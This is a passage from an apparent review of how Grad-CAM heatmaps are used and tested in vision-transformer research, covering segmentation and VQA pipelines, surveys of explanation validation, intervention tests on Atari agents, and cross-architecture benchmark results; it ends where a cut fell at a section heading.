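In 135 of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues audited (77%), the Grad-CAM heatmap only illustrates the text. In 23 (13%) it is a working part of a method, and in 17 (10%) it is used for quantitative analysis. Authors document how the heatmap is computed far more often when a method or analysis depends on it. By a count from the audit's coding table, 18 of the 23 method papers define a Grad-CAM adaptation for transformers or follow a published one, compared with 4 of the 17 analysis papers and 5 of the 135 that use the heatmap only as illustration.

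Pipeline and analysis papers together made up about a quarter of the papers in Wall and colleagues' table each year (11 of 43 in 2023, 15 of 63 in 2024 and 9 of 40 in 2025). These counts do not show a clear increase, although Wall and colleagues write that researchers increasingly treat Grad-CAM as an operational component and not only as a picture.

### Visualisation and quantitative analysis

The lung-nodule classifier SE-ViT is an example of visualisation. After the model classifies a nodule, a separate calculation produces a heatmap for the reader. The heatmap has no effect on the classification. Wall and colleagues cite SE-ViT among the papers that use such maps as evidence that a transformer focuses on relevant parts of the image. This conclusion depends on comparing the heatmap with the image by eye. Readers also can't recompute SE-ViT's heatmap from the printed formula.

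In quantitative analysis, researchers compute a number from the map and use it to draw a conclusion. Chefer and colleagues, for example, used Grad-CAM as a baseline for their own explanation method. They used the best version of Grad-CAM they had found, but, as Wall and colleagues point out, the result shows only how the new method compares with that version. Judging by their titles, most of the 17 analysis papers propose or test explanation methods, so this limitation probably applies to many of them.

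The coding table gives each paper one role, although some papers have several. It lists ALBEF under visualisation, but Li and colleagues also used its heatmaps to measure how often the model found the region a phrase describes. Moving ALBEF to the analysis group would change the counts above to 5 of 18 analysis papers and 4 of 134 visualisation papers.

### From heatmaps to segmentation labels

CLIP-ES, the pipeline by Lin and colleagues, uses CLIP's heatmaps to produce training labels for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Drawing these labels by hand takes a lot of work. CLIP-ES needs only a list of the objects in each image.

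The first heatmap for a class is usually incomplete, so CLIP-ES spreads its scores to related patches. It converts the attention weights between patches into a symmetric matrix $A$, in which a high value means that two patches are closely related. If $M_c$ is the heatmap for class $c$, written as a list of patch scores, the refined map is

$$M_c^{\text{refined}} = B_c \odot A^t M_c$$

Here $t$ is the number of times the scores spread, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The mask $B_c$ limits the spread to rectangles around the regions where the first map exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.4 for the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs and 0.7 for the larger COCO collection.

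A dense conditional random field, a standard smoothing step, then cleans up the result. Lin and colleagues train a separate CNN on these labels as if a person had drawn them, except that the training ignores pixels with uncertain scores. The trained CNN segments new images without a heatmap, but errors in the heatmaps can still affect it because its training labels came from them.

The table shows how two changes to the heatmap affect the labels on the VOC training images. The numbers are mean overlaps with hand-drawn labels, in per cent.

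| Version of CLIP-ES | First heatmap | After spreading | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the average patch token, one image size | 58.6 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Score from [CLS], one image size | 43.8 | 62.4 | Not reported |
| Score from the average patch token, several image sizes | 62.4 | 70.5 | 74.1 |

Taking the score from [CLS] changes the gradient target. Refinement reduces the resulting gap only from 14.8 to 8.4 points, so the CNN would still train on noticeably different labels. Together, the softmax and the added background classes raised the overlap for boats by 22.8 points.

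Combining several image sizes improves the first heatmap by 3.8 points but makes the final labels slightly worse. A heatmap that matches the objects better can therefore be a worse input for the next step.

*Iterative Few-shot Semantic Segmentation from Image Label Text* (2023) found a related effect in few-shot segmentation, where a model learns a new class from a few example images with masks. The paper compared Grad-CAM masks to masks based on the similarity between each image location and the class name. The two were about equally good when used directly as predictions, but when they served as examples for the segmentation model, the Grad-CAM masks gave results nearly 10% better. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that Grad-CAM makes better use of the pretrained image encoder.

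### Selecting patches for a question

*Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a heatmap to help a language model that can't process images answer questions about them. BLIP scores how well the image matches the question, and the heatmap shows how relevant each image patch is to that score. The system then samples 20 patches, with more relevant patches more likely to be chosen, and BLIP's captioning branch generates a caption from only these patches. The system repeats the sampling and captioning until it has 100 captions, and the language model answers the question from the captions alone.

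In one example, a system is asked whether a photograph of kites has an audience in the background. Captions based on the whole image mention only the kites, and the system answers "no". When the captions are based on patches chosen using the heatmap, one mentions a crowd watching, and the system correctly answers "yes".

Tiong and colleagues also used three sets of questions to measure how much the heatmap contributes. The table shows the accuracy in per cent. All rows except the first are for 100 captions.

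| Patches available to the captioner | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No captions | 33.4 | 10.3 | 25.9 |
| All patches | 58.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 |
| Random patches | 58.4 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| Patches sampled by heatmap relevance | 62.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from having captions at all. On VQAv2, captions of random patches add 25 points, and the heatmap adds another 3.7. The comparison with random patches is still useful because it shows that the heatmap contains information about where to look.

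The choice of layer affects which patches the captioner can receive. A patch with zero relevance is never sampled. In the last cross-attention layer, the gradients for individual words can vanish, so the question might no longer influence which patches are selected. Wall and colleagues say that Tiong and colleagues do not specify their layer, but Tiong and colleagues name the eighth cross-attention layer in their implementation details.

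### Finding objects from phrases and prompting a segmentation model

IteRPrimE uses heatmaps in referring segmentation, where a system outlines the object described by a phrase. The basic procedure makes one cross-attention heatmap per word and averages them. According to Wall and colleagues, IteRPrimE treats this as a weakness because every word counts equally. It therefore gives more weight to the primary word and refines the map over several rounds.

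To see why the weighting can matter, suppose the phrase is "dog by the red chair" and we consider only its three content words.

| Word | Score for the dog | Score for the chair |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| red | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| chair | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Plain average | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average with "dog" counted four times | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The plain average selects the chair, although the phrase refers to the dog. The same mistake would make a heatmap in a figure somewhat misleading, but it makes the pipeline select the wrong object.

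*Enhancing Prompt Generation with Adaptive Refinement for Camouflaged Object Detection* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a heatmap to find objects that blend into their surroundings. The system relies on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object when given a prompt indicating its location. A vision-language model compares the image with a noun, and its gradient-weighted cross-attention gives a heatmap of the object's rough location. A refinement module improves this location before SAM receives it as a prompt. If the heatmap highlights leaves instead of the animal, SAM may outline the leaves unless the refinement module corrects the error. The paper reports that the whole system outperforms most leading methods, but this result alone does not show how good the original heatmap was, because the refinement module also affects performance.

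Other pipelines use the map to discard parts of the input. *Adaptive Token Tuning*, a method for attacking image classifiers, is more likely to drop low-scoring patches from its perturbation. *Principles of Visual Tokens* uses a Grad-CAM-style map to estimate the importance of each video token. The map's target is the score of the true class, so computing it requires labeled videos.

Heatmaps can also be used to train the model they explain, in which case they are not purely post hoc. The pipeline group includes *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations* (2023) and *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (2024), which, judging by their titles, train models to produce more consistent heatmaps. A convincing heatmap from such a model is weaker evidence of what the model relies on, because the model was trained to produce convincing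 heatmaps.

### Why good task performance does not show faithfulness

Pipelines have an advantage over illustrations, because their authors can measure whether the heatmap helps. However, this measures usefulness. Suppose $f$ is the model score that the heatmap is meant to explain, $M_f(x)$ is the heatmap for image $x$, and $T$ is the rest of the system. An evaluation on $n$ images computes

$$\text{task performance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s\big(T(x, M_f(x)),\, \text{correct answer for } x\big)$$

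where $s$ rewards outputs that match the correct answer. Nothing in this formula compares the heatmap with the parts of the image on which $f$ depends. Any other map that led to the same outputs would get the same result, even if it had nothing to do with $f$.

A faithful map can even be less useful. Lin and colleagues noticed that CLIP's heatmaps for "person" tended to cover only faces, while the hand-drawn labels cover the whole body. They suspected that CLIP treats people and their clothes as separate categories. When they replaced "person" with "person with clothes, people, human", the heatmaps' overlap with the labels rose from 43.6% to 51.6%. The original map may have been correct about CLIP, which may need little more than a face to match an image with the word "person", but it was a poor label for a body. The new map is more useful partly because it shows something different, which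 is where the image matches a text that mentions clothes.

The same applies to the rest of the text that CLIP receives. Lin and colleagues compared 20 text templates and chose "a clean origami" followed by the class name. This is sensible for a system that needs good masks, but it doesn't imply that CLIP recognises ordinary photographs as origami.

In newer segmentation systems, a map can be useful without explaining a prediction. *Exploring CLIP's Dense Knowledge for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) scores each image patch by its similarity to a text description of the class, without using gradients. The paper still calls the result a CAM and turns it into training labels. *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an image-editing model the instruction "remove" followed by a phrase describing an object. It then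 locates the object by summing the attention between the image and the instruction over all words and blocks.

*RefAM* (2025) explicitly distinguishes explaining a model from using its attention for a task. It credits a competing method, ConceptAttention, with insight into a model's internals, and describes its own use of attention as a practical tool for segmentation. Papers that use Grad-CAM in a pipeline could make the same distinction, since their results remain valid even if the heatmap explains the model poorly.

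### Role and specification in the coding table

The audit reports roles and citations separately, but its coding table lists both for every paper. The next table counts the papers that define a ViT adaptation of Grad-CAM or follow a published one. The last column excludes the 13 papers that define an adaptation.

| Role | Vision-language papers | Other vision papers | All papers | Without the 13 adaptation papers |
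|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 15 of 16 | 3 of 7 | 18 of 23 (78%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Quantitative analysis | 1 of 2 | 3 of 15 | 4 of 17 (24%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Visualisation only | 4 of 36 | 1 of 99 | 5 of 135 (4%) | 3 of 133 (2%) |

The total is 27 instead of the audit's 26 because it includes the second follower of *Plug-and-Play VQA*. Both followers are pipeline papers, so leaving one out would change the first row to 17 of 23 (74%).

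The difference between pipelines and illustrations is large, partly because of how Wall and colleagues selected the papers. They picked the 13 adaptation papers partly for their detail. Nine of the 13 are pipeline papers, and a paper that presents a new system has to describe its parts. The difference remains large in the last column, which removes this effect.

Another possible explanation is that pipelines are more common in vision-language research, where authors could follow ALBEF's ready-made procedure. Comparing only vision-language papers removes most of this effect, and the gap is still 15 of 16 against 4 of 36. Other vision papers show a gap in the same direction, but only seven of them are pipeline papers.

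Counting a citation of pytorch-grad-cam as a source for the adaptation also changes the result little. The figures become 19 of 23 for pipelines, 10 of 17 for analysis and 15 of 135 for visualisation. The figure for analysis changes most because six of those papers use the library.

Papers that build a heatmap into a system can still describe it poorly. Among the five remaining pipeline papers, one uses pytorch-grad-cam, one mentions Chefer and colleagues in passing, two cite only Grad-CAM work for CNNs, and one cites no Grad-CAM work. The audit also lists five of the nine pipeline adaptations as unclear on at least one point.

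The counts cover only Grad-CAM on transformers. The segmentation papers from 2025 and 2026 described above both give a formula for their maps, which fits the idea that authors describe what their system needs. But two papers are far too few to show that the pattern holds for other explanation methods.

### Whether an illustration needs less detail

The low figure for visualisation is arguably not a serious problem. If a heatmap only illustrates a paper, no other result depends on it, and the authors may prefer to use their limited space to describe the model. Wall and colleagues partly agree, since they consider ambiguity more serious in a pipeline. They also accept that not every paper has room for a derivation, and suggest citing a work that fully defines the procedure.

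The argument is less convincing when a caption draws a conclusion from the figure. "The model focuses on the lesion" is a claim about the model, whereas "Example heatmaps for three images" only describes what is shown. To check that claim, readers need to know how the authors made the map, just as they would for a measurement. Wall and colleagues set out to study such claims, but their coding table has no column for them, so it is unknown how many of the 135 papers draw conclusions from their heatmaps rather than only show them.

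Papers that use heatmaps only as illustrations also have fewer ways to notice a bad choice. Tiong and colleagues show four example heatmaps and write that one can "clearly observe" more relevant information in the resulting captions, but they also test this claim on thousands of questions by comparing with random patches. A poor choice of layer could also have lowered the system's accuracy, which would have given them a reason to look for a better one.

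A visualisation paper usually has no such feedback if its authors keep the map that looks best. How much detail the paper gives about a heatmap should therefore depend on what the authors conclude from it, even if it appears in only one figure. Wall and colleagues similarly advise reviewers in high-stakes fields such as medical imaging that claims based on a heatmap should be in proportion to the detail with which the paper describes it.

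## How often papers test the explanations they show

Estimates of how often authors test their explanations vary widely because surveys cover different papers and define a test differently. The share of papers that involve people in the evaluation ranges from under 1% to over 25%. Findings on what authors check are more consistent. In medical imaging, authors mostly check whether an explanation looks right to a person, and rarely check whether the model's output depends on the highlighted features.

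None of these surveys is limited to Grad-CAM on transformers. Wall and colleagues found that 77% of the papers they audited use the heatmap only as an illustration, but they did not record whether anyone had tested the heatmaps. The evidence on testing therefore comes from broader surveys of explainable AI (XAI), which also cover explanations in the form of text, rules or lists of important features.

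### Papers that propose explanation methods

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers from 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They searched titles for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", which gave 606 results. Screening left 361 papers, 312 of which introduced a new explanation method.

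Of these 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% of the papers, and a user study in 22%. At least 13% had both, since no more than 67% went beyond anecdotes. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers.

The 58% is an upper limit on the share of papers that measured faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues distinguish 12 properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (agreement with what people already know or expect). Comparing a heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object measures coherence, while deleting the highest-scoring features and recording how the output changes measures correctness. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one property, often coherence.

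Authors most often measured coherence and output-completeness, followed by correctness. Output-completeness is how well the explanation accounts for the model's output. Some tests of it intervene on the input, for example by keeping only the highlighted features and checking whether the model makes the same decision. Many method papers therefore did more than compare explanations with human expectations.

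These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they end in the year vision transformers appeared. They may also be slightly low, because the reviewers did not read appendices. Nauta and colleagues report lower figures from two earlier surveys. In one, from 2018, 5% of papers evaluated and quantified their method. In the other, 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. In Nauta and colleagues' own sample, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly in the later years, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

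Later papers do not always quote the review correctly. Elangovan and Ting (2026) correctly report in the main text of *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that one in three studies relies on anecdotes alone. In the appendix, however, they describe the same review as covering 606 papers from 2016 to 2022, with 45% relying on anecdotes. The review's search returned 606 results before screening, and neither the dates nor the 45% matches the review.

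Authors who propose methods for medical images seem to test them less. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, reviewed 68 studies published between January 2012 and July 2021. To be included, a study had to present and evaluate a technique for making a model more transparent. In 40 studies (59%), the authors validated the technique by showing heatmaps or feature rankings and commenting on them. In 49 (72%), they reported no metric beyond performance on the main task, such as diagnostic accuracy.

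Only three studies tested the system with its intended users. In one, eight radiologists tried to predict the model's diagnosis and judged whether they would certify the model for similar images. In another, 14 pathologists rated a decision-support tool and preferred it to a CNN without explanations, but the researchers did not measure whether the tool improved the pathologists' diagnoses. In the third, a dermatologist helped an algorithm group images, which produced better groups than a fully automatic method.

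Chen and colleagues do not count four other studies in which one or two people gave an opinion on the explanations. Including them would raise the share of studies with human evaluation from 4% to 10%.

### Papers that use explanations in cancer imaging

The largest recent survey in radiology, Fotopoulos (2026) in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, covers 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, more than half of them in 2024. To be included, a study had to apply AI to radiological images of cancer and describe its explanation method in some detail, but did not have to propose a new one.

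Of the 371 studies, 305 (82%) used only post hoc explanation methods. Of these 305, 163 (53.4%) used visualisation, such as heatmaps, and 73 of the 163 used Grad-CAM or CAM. The abstract mistakenly gives the visualisation figure as "163/371, 53.4%", but 163 is 43.9% of 371.

The next table shows how authors validated their explanations, with every share recalculated for the full set of 371.

| Validation of the explanation | Studies | Share of all 371 |
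|---|---|---|
| By experts or users | 104 | 28.0% |
| By mixed methods | 74 | 19.9% |
| By quantitative metrics | 10 | 2.7% |
| By comparison with clinical or biological knowledge | 8 | 2.2% |
| Any validation | 193 | 52.0% |
| No validation | 178 | 48.0% |

The counts for the four types add up to 196, three more than the 193 studies with any validation. Fotopoulos explains that some studies fall into several categories, which is odd because studies that combined methods have their own category. Two percentages in the text, 53% for experts and 37.7% for mixed methods, fit a total of 196 better than 193. The difference barely affects the main result, since 196 studies would be 52.8% of the total.

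Expert validation usually meant that doctors judged whether an explanation seemed plausible. The ten studies with quantitative metrics mostly used measures such as the area under the curve, which shows how well a model separates sick from healthy patients. It does not measure the quality of a post hoc heatmap. The model makes its prediction without the heatmap, so replacing the heatmap with random noise would not change the area under the curve.

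The 52% figure is therefore much too high an estimate of the share of studies that tested faithfulness. Excluding the 104 studies that relied on experts or users, at most 92 studies, or 25%, tested it. Even that estimate is generous, because the mixed-methods studies typically combined expert opinion with another type of validation, which could again be a measure of the model's accuracy.

Fotopoulos also reports that validation was more common for mammography (76.9%) and ultrasound (72.2%) than for CT (44.8%) and MRI (43.1%). These percentages probably come from a subset of the studies, because no whole number of the 63 ultrasound studies gives 72.2%, and the other three percentages don't match whole numbers of studies either. The difference is large, but it is unclear how many studies it is based on.

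With shared code, other researchers could recompute a heatmap that the text does not fully specify and run the missing tests themselves. Only 65 of the 371 studies (17.5%) shared any, even counting code that authors offered on request. The proportion was 15.8% for 2017 to 2023 and 19.0% for 2024. The review's table of study-level data is available only on request, so readers cannot easily check a particular study's classification.

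A second recent review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Cancer Classification in Medical Imaging* (Ghauth and Kustiawan, 2026), differs in excluding studies that did not evaluate their explanations, so it cannot be used to estimate how common evaluation is. It covers 46 studies published between January 2020 and February 2026. Grad-CAM appears in 34 of them, and eight use a ViT or a CNN-ViT hybrid.

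In 27 of the 46 studies (59%), the authors evaluated the explanations by eye, for instance by checking whether a heatmap covered the tumour. Experts assessed the explanations in ten studies, eight studies combined qualitative and quantitative methods, and five were purely quantitative. These groups overlap, and two of the five "purely quantitative" studies are also listed as having expert validation.

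Eight studies compared the heatmap pixel by pixel with a marked lesion, which tests localisation. Ghauth and Kustiawan found fewer tests of faithfulness, such as removing the highlighted pixels and running the model again.

### How a keyword search produced the figure of 0.7%

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation. They read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

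This calculation assumes that the other 18,001 papers contain no human studies, but the researchers did not read them. They searched only titles and abstracts, for a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so "user study" did not match, and neither did "participants" or "radiologists". An abstract that said "We ran a user study with 40 radiologists" would have counted as having no human evaluation unless another phrase in it matched.

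If $q$ is the share of the 18,001 unread papers that do contain a human study, the true rate is

$$r = \frac{128 + 18{,}001\,q}{18{,}254}$$

This gives the published 0.7% when $q = 0$, 5.6% when $q = 5\%$, and 20.4% when $q = 20\%$. The result depends almost entirely on the papers nobody read. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search is imprecise and argue that even a tenfold error would bring the rate to only 7%, but they give no evidence that the error is at most tenfold. Nauta and colleagues found a rate of 22% in the conference papers they read in full.

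The denominator has problems too. It includes papers that may not need a human study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, although Suh and colleagues believe these are a small minority. It also leaves out papers whose titles and abstracts mention only "Grad-CAM" or "saliency maps", because the search required a term like "explainable AI". This may exclude many of the papers that Wall and colleagues audited.

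The findings from the 237 papers they read are more reliable. Of these papers, 109 (46%) had no human evaluation of the explanations, even though their title or abstract contained a phrase that suggested one. Some used human feedback to train the model, and some compared its explanations with human labels. In others, the authors considered their method explainable by design and saw no need to test it.

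Several of the 128 human studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and a number of others relied on two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously flawed alternative. The number of human studies is therefore higher than the number that provide good evidence. Human studies also don't measure faithfulness, because people can understand an explanation that is wrong about the model.

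### Claims about game-playing agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted individual claims instead. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Researchers often train these agents on Atari video games and use saliency maps to explain how the agents play.

A survey of 90 papers found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence, for a total of 46 claims. The maps were of four types. Jacobian maps use gradients, perturbation maps blur part of the screen, object maps hide a whole object, and attention maps use the model's attention weights.

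| Type of map | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further test |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 19 of 21 | None |
| Perturbation | 9 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Attention | 8 of 9 | None |
| Object | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All types | 40 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

In all 46 claims, the researchers treat the highlighted area as what the agent focuses on, and in 40 (87%) they also use the map to explain the agent's behaviour. For example, one claim about a racing game is that the agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and gets ready for the next race.

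Only three claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers suspected that the agent had memorised positions, so they added an extra pellet beside a familiar path. The agent left the pellet and continued on its usual route. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the visualisations suggested that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. In further games, it mostly died of suffocation.

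A few papers heavily influence the 7% figure. A count of the 46 claims listed in the appendix shows that 17 come from a single paper, and none of those 17 is among the three with further evidence. Counting papers instead of claims gives 2 of 11, or 18%. Both samples are small, but most of the explanations clearly rested only on the map and the observed behaviour.

Atrey and colleagues also object that no observation could disprove some of the claims. Their example is the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what would count as evidence that the agent had understood the diver correctly. But the claim could be made testable by replacing divers with enemies in otherwise identical scenes and checking whether the agent behaves the same way.

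Atrey and colleagues recommend making such claims testable by stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the agent behaves as predicted. Blurring pixels is not enough, because it produces images that the game would never show. The team instead used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move objects or change the score and then draws a normal screen. They trained agents on two games and tested three hypotheses.

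#### Tunnels in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. One saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to support this claim. Atrey and colleagues tested it by moving the bricks, and the tunnel with them, sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The pattern also changed when the researchers mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

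The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was. This counts against the general claim, although the agent may still have learned to use a tunnel in one particular place.

#### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to navigate the board. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, or making it count down from 3,000.

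All four changes affected the agent's reward, to different degrees, but the saliency of the score barely changed. For object maps, the correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these as statistically insignificant, but the appendix table gives very small p-values for three of the four. Whether or not they are significant, the correlations are weak, and even one of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

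The map was partly right, because changing the score affected how well the agent played. But the map did not show how the agent used the score, or which changes would harm its play most.

#### Enemies in Amidar

Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, so the third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player across 1,000 frames. They then moved the enemies closer or further away and measured the saliency again.

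They conclude that distance and saliency were not correlated even before the intervention. Their tables only partly support this. For perturbation maps, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.19 to −0.32, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient, as the hypothesis predicts. When they moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 and had no consistent direction. This arguably strengthens the case for interventions, because someone who only watched the game would have found modest support for a hypothesis that the experiment did not confirm.

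These experiments show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can fail a direct test. They do not show that the 46 published claims are false, because the researchers trained their own agents, used only two games and chose hypotheses that looked interesting. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

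The next table compares the five surveys that count papers. The last column shows how many papers involved people in evaluating the explanations, as each survey defines it.

| Survey | Papers in the denominator | Condition for inclusion | Evaluation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312, from 2014–2020 | Introduces an explanation method at one of 12 conferences | 22% |
| Chen and colleagues | 68, from 2012–2021 | Presents and evaluates a transparency technique for medical images | 3 (4%) |
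| Fotopoulos | 371, from 2017–2024 | Applies explainable AI to radiological images of cancer | 104 (28%), without mixed methods |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254, from about a decade | Contains a term like "explainable AI" in the title or abstract | 128 (0.7%) |
| Ghauth and Kustiawan | 46, from 2020–2026 | Evaluates an explanation of a cancer classifier | 10 (22%) |

The plain average of these five percentages is about 15%. Pooling all the papers gives 1.6%, because the 18,254 papers from the keyword search far outnumber the rest. Neither number describes a real group of papers. Some papers may also appear in more than one survey, since the periods and subjects overlap.

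The results differ partly because researchers who propose an explanation method have to persuade reviewers that it works, which gives them a strong incentive to test it. Researchers who build a cancer classifier can justify it by its accuracy and add a heatmap at the end. These incentives don't fully explain the differences, because the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed also proposed techniques, and most of them offered only illustrations. Standards in medical imaging may also differ from those at machine-learning conferences.

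The meaning of "validated" also varies between surveys, so the same evidence can fall into different categories. Suppose a paper shows three Grad-CAM heatmaps with a remark that they cover the tumour. Nauta and colleagues would call this anecdotal evidence, while Chen and colleagues would count it as qualitative validation. Ghauth and Kustiawan would treat it as evaluation by visual inspection and a reason to include the paper. Fotopoulos might count it as expert validation if the remark came from a radiologist who took part in the study.

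Comparisons within a single survey avoid most of these problems, and in medical imaging they all show that metrics are used less often than examples or human judgment. Chen and colleagues found 40 studies that relied on showing examples, and at most 19 with any metric for the explanation. Fotopoulos counts 104 studies with expert or user validation and 10 with quantitative metrics, while Ghauth and Kustiawan count 27 with visual inspection and 5 that were purely quantitative. By contrast, more of the conference papers had a quantitative evaluation than relied on anecdotes alone, though authors often measured agreement with human expectations.

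Such checks are least useful when an explanation is plausible but wrong. The Breakout map would probably have passed one because it highlighted the tunnel, where a human player would look.

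## How much the architecture and the unreported choices change the result

Choices that papers don't report can considerably change a heatmap's test results. In one benchmark, Grad-CAM on a ViT-B/16 looked about seven times less stable with one piece of software than with another. Researchers have measured only some of these effects, mostly on localisation or stability rather than faithfulness. In one of the clearest reports of Grad-CAM failing on a transformer, it scored near random on images of silicon wafers, possibly because the chosen layer produces blank maps.

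### What the tests measure

In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels in order of their heatmap score, highest first. If $p(f)$ is the probability that the model still gives its original class after losing a fraction $f$ of the pixels, the result is the area under the curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p(f)\,df$$

In a deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels first, a low value means that the output depended on those pixels. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high value is better. Both results also depend on how damaged images affect the model's output, so they need a baseline that removes or adds pixels in random order.

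The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the saliency map's total value that falls on the labelled object, instead of checking only the highest-valued pixel.

To measure max-sensitivity, the researcher changes the image slightly several times and records the largest change in the heatmap. A low value means the map is stable but not necessarily faithful, since a map that was the same for every image would get a perfect score.

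### Whether rankings from CNNs carry over

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight models, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with pixel-level object masks. The models include a CNN (ResNet-50), a standard ViT and several newer designs. The two EfficientViT models use linear attention, which omits the softmax and takes less compute. The table shows Grad-CAM results before the slash and Grad-CAM++ results after it.

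| Model | Pointing game, box around object | Energy inside object mask | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 1.94 / 17.18 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 1.74 |
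| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 1.19 / 1.17 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 1.70 / 1.68 |

The perfect scores in the first column come from an easy test. The box around the object covers 59% of the average image, so even a random point scores about 0.61. With the exact masks, which cover 18% of the average image, Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B falls from 1.00 to 0.51. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the box test is saturated, because a compact map near the centre of the image passes it almost every time.

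They also conclude that rankings of methods transfer poorly between architectures. On average, the rankings for two models had a correlation of 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But this figure comes from the saturated box test. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so tiny differences decide much of the order.

For the six methods with mask scores, the ResNet-50 ranking by those scores correlates at 0.82 to 0.97 with the rankings on the five models from ViT-B/16 to MobileViT-v2, according to a calculation from the published table. The box test gives only 0.50 to 0.70 for the same methods and models. With the two EfficientViT models, the mask-based correlation is about −0.1. Six methods are too few for precise estimates, but CNN rankings for localisation seem to carry over fairly well to most of these transformers, though not to those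 with linear attention.

Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information so evenly that the last feature map becomes too flat for Grad-CAM. In 20 images, the values in EfficientViT's last feature map varied about half as much across positions as those in Swin's. The models also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of attention.

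The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness and cannot show whether Grad-CAM is less faithful on a ViT than on a CNN. One metric, faithfulness correlation, compares heatmap scores with the change in the model's output when the researcher alters groups of pixels. Every average was between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. On a second metric, Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to 0.013 on ViT-B/16, but the differences between methods were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

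### Why Grad-CAM++ is unstable on a ViT

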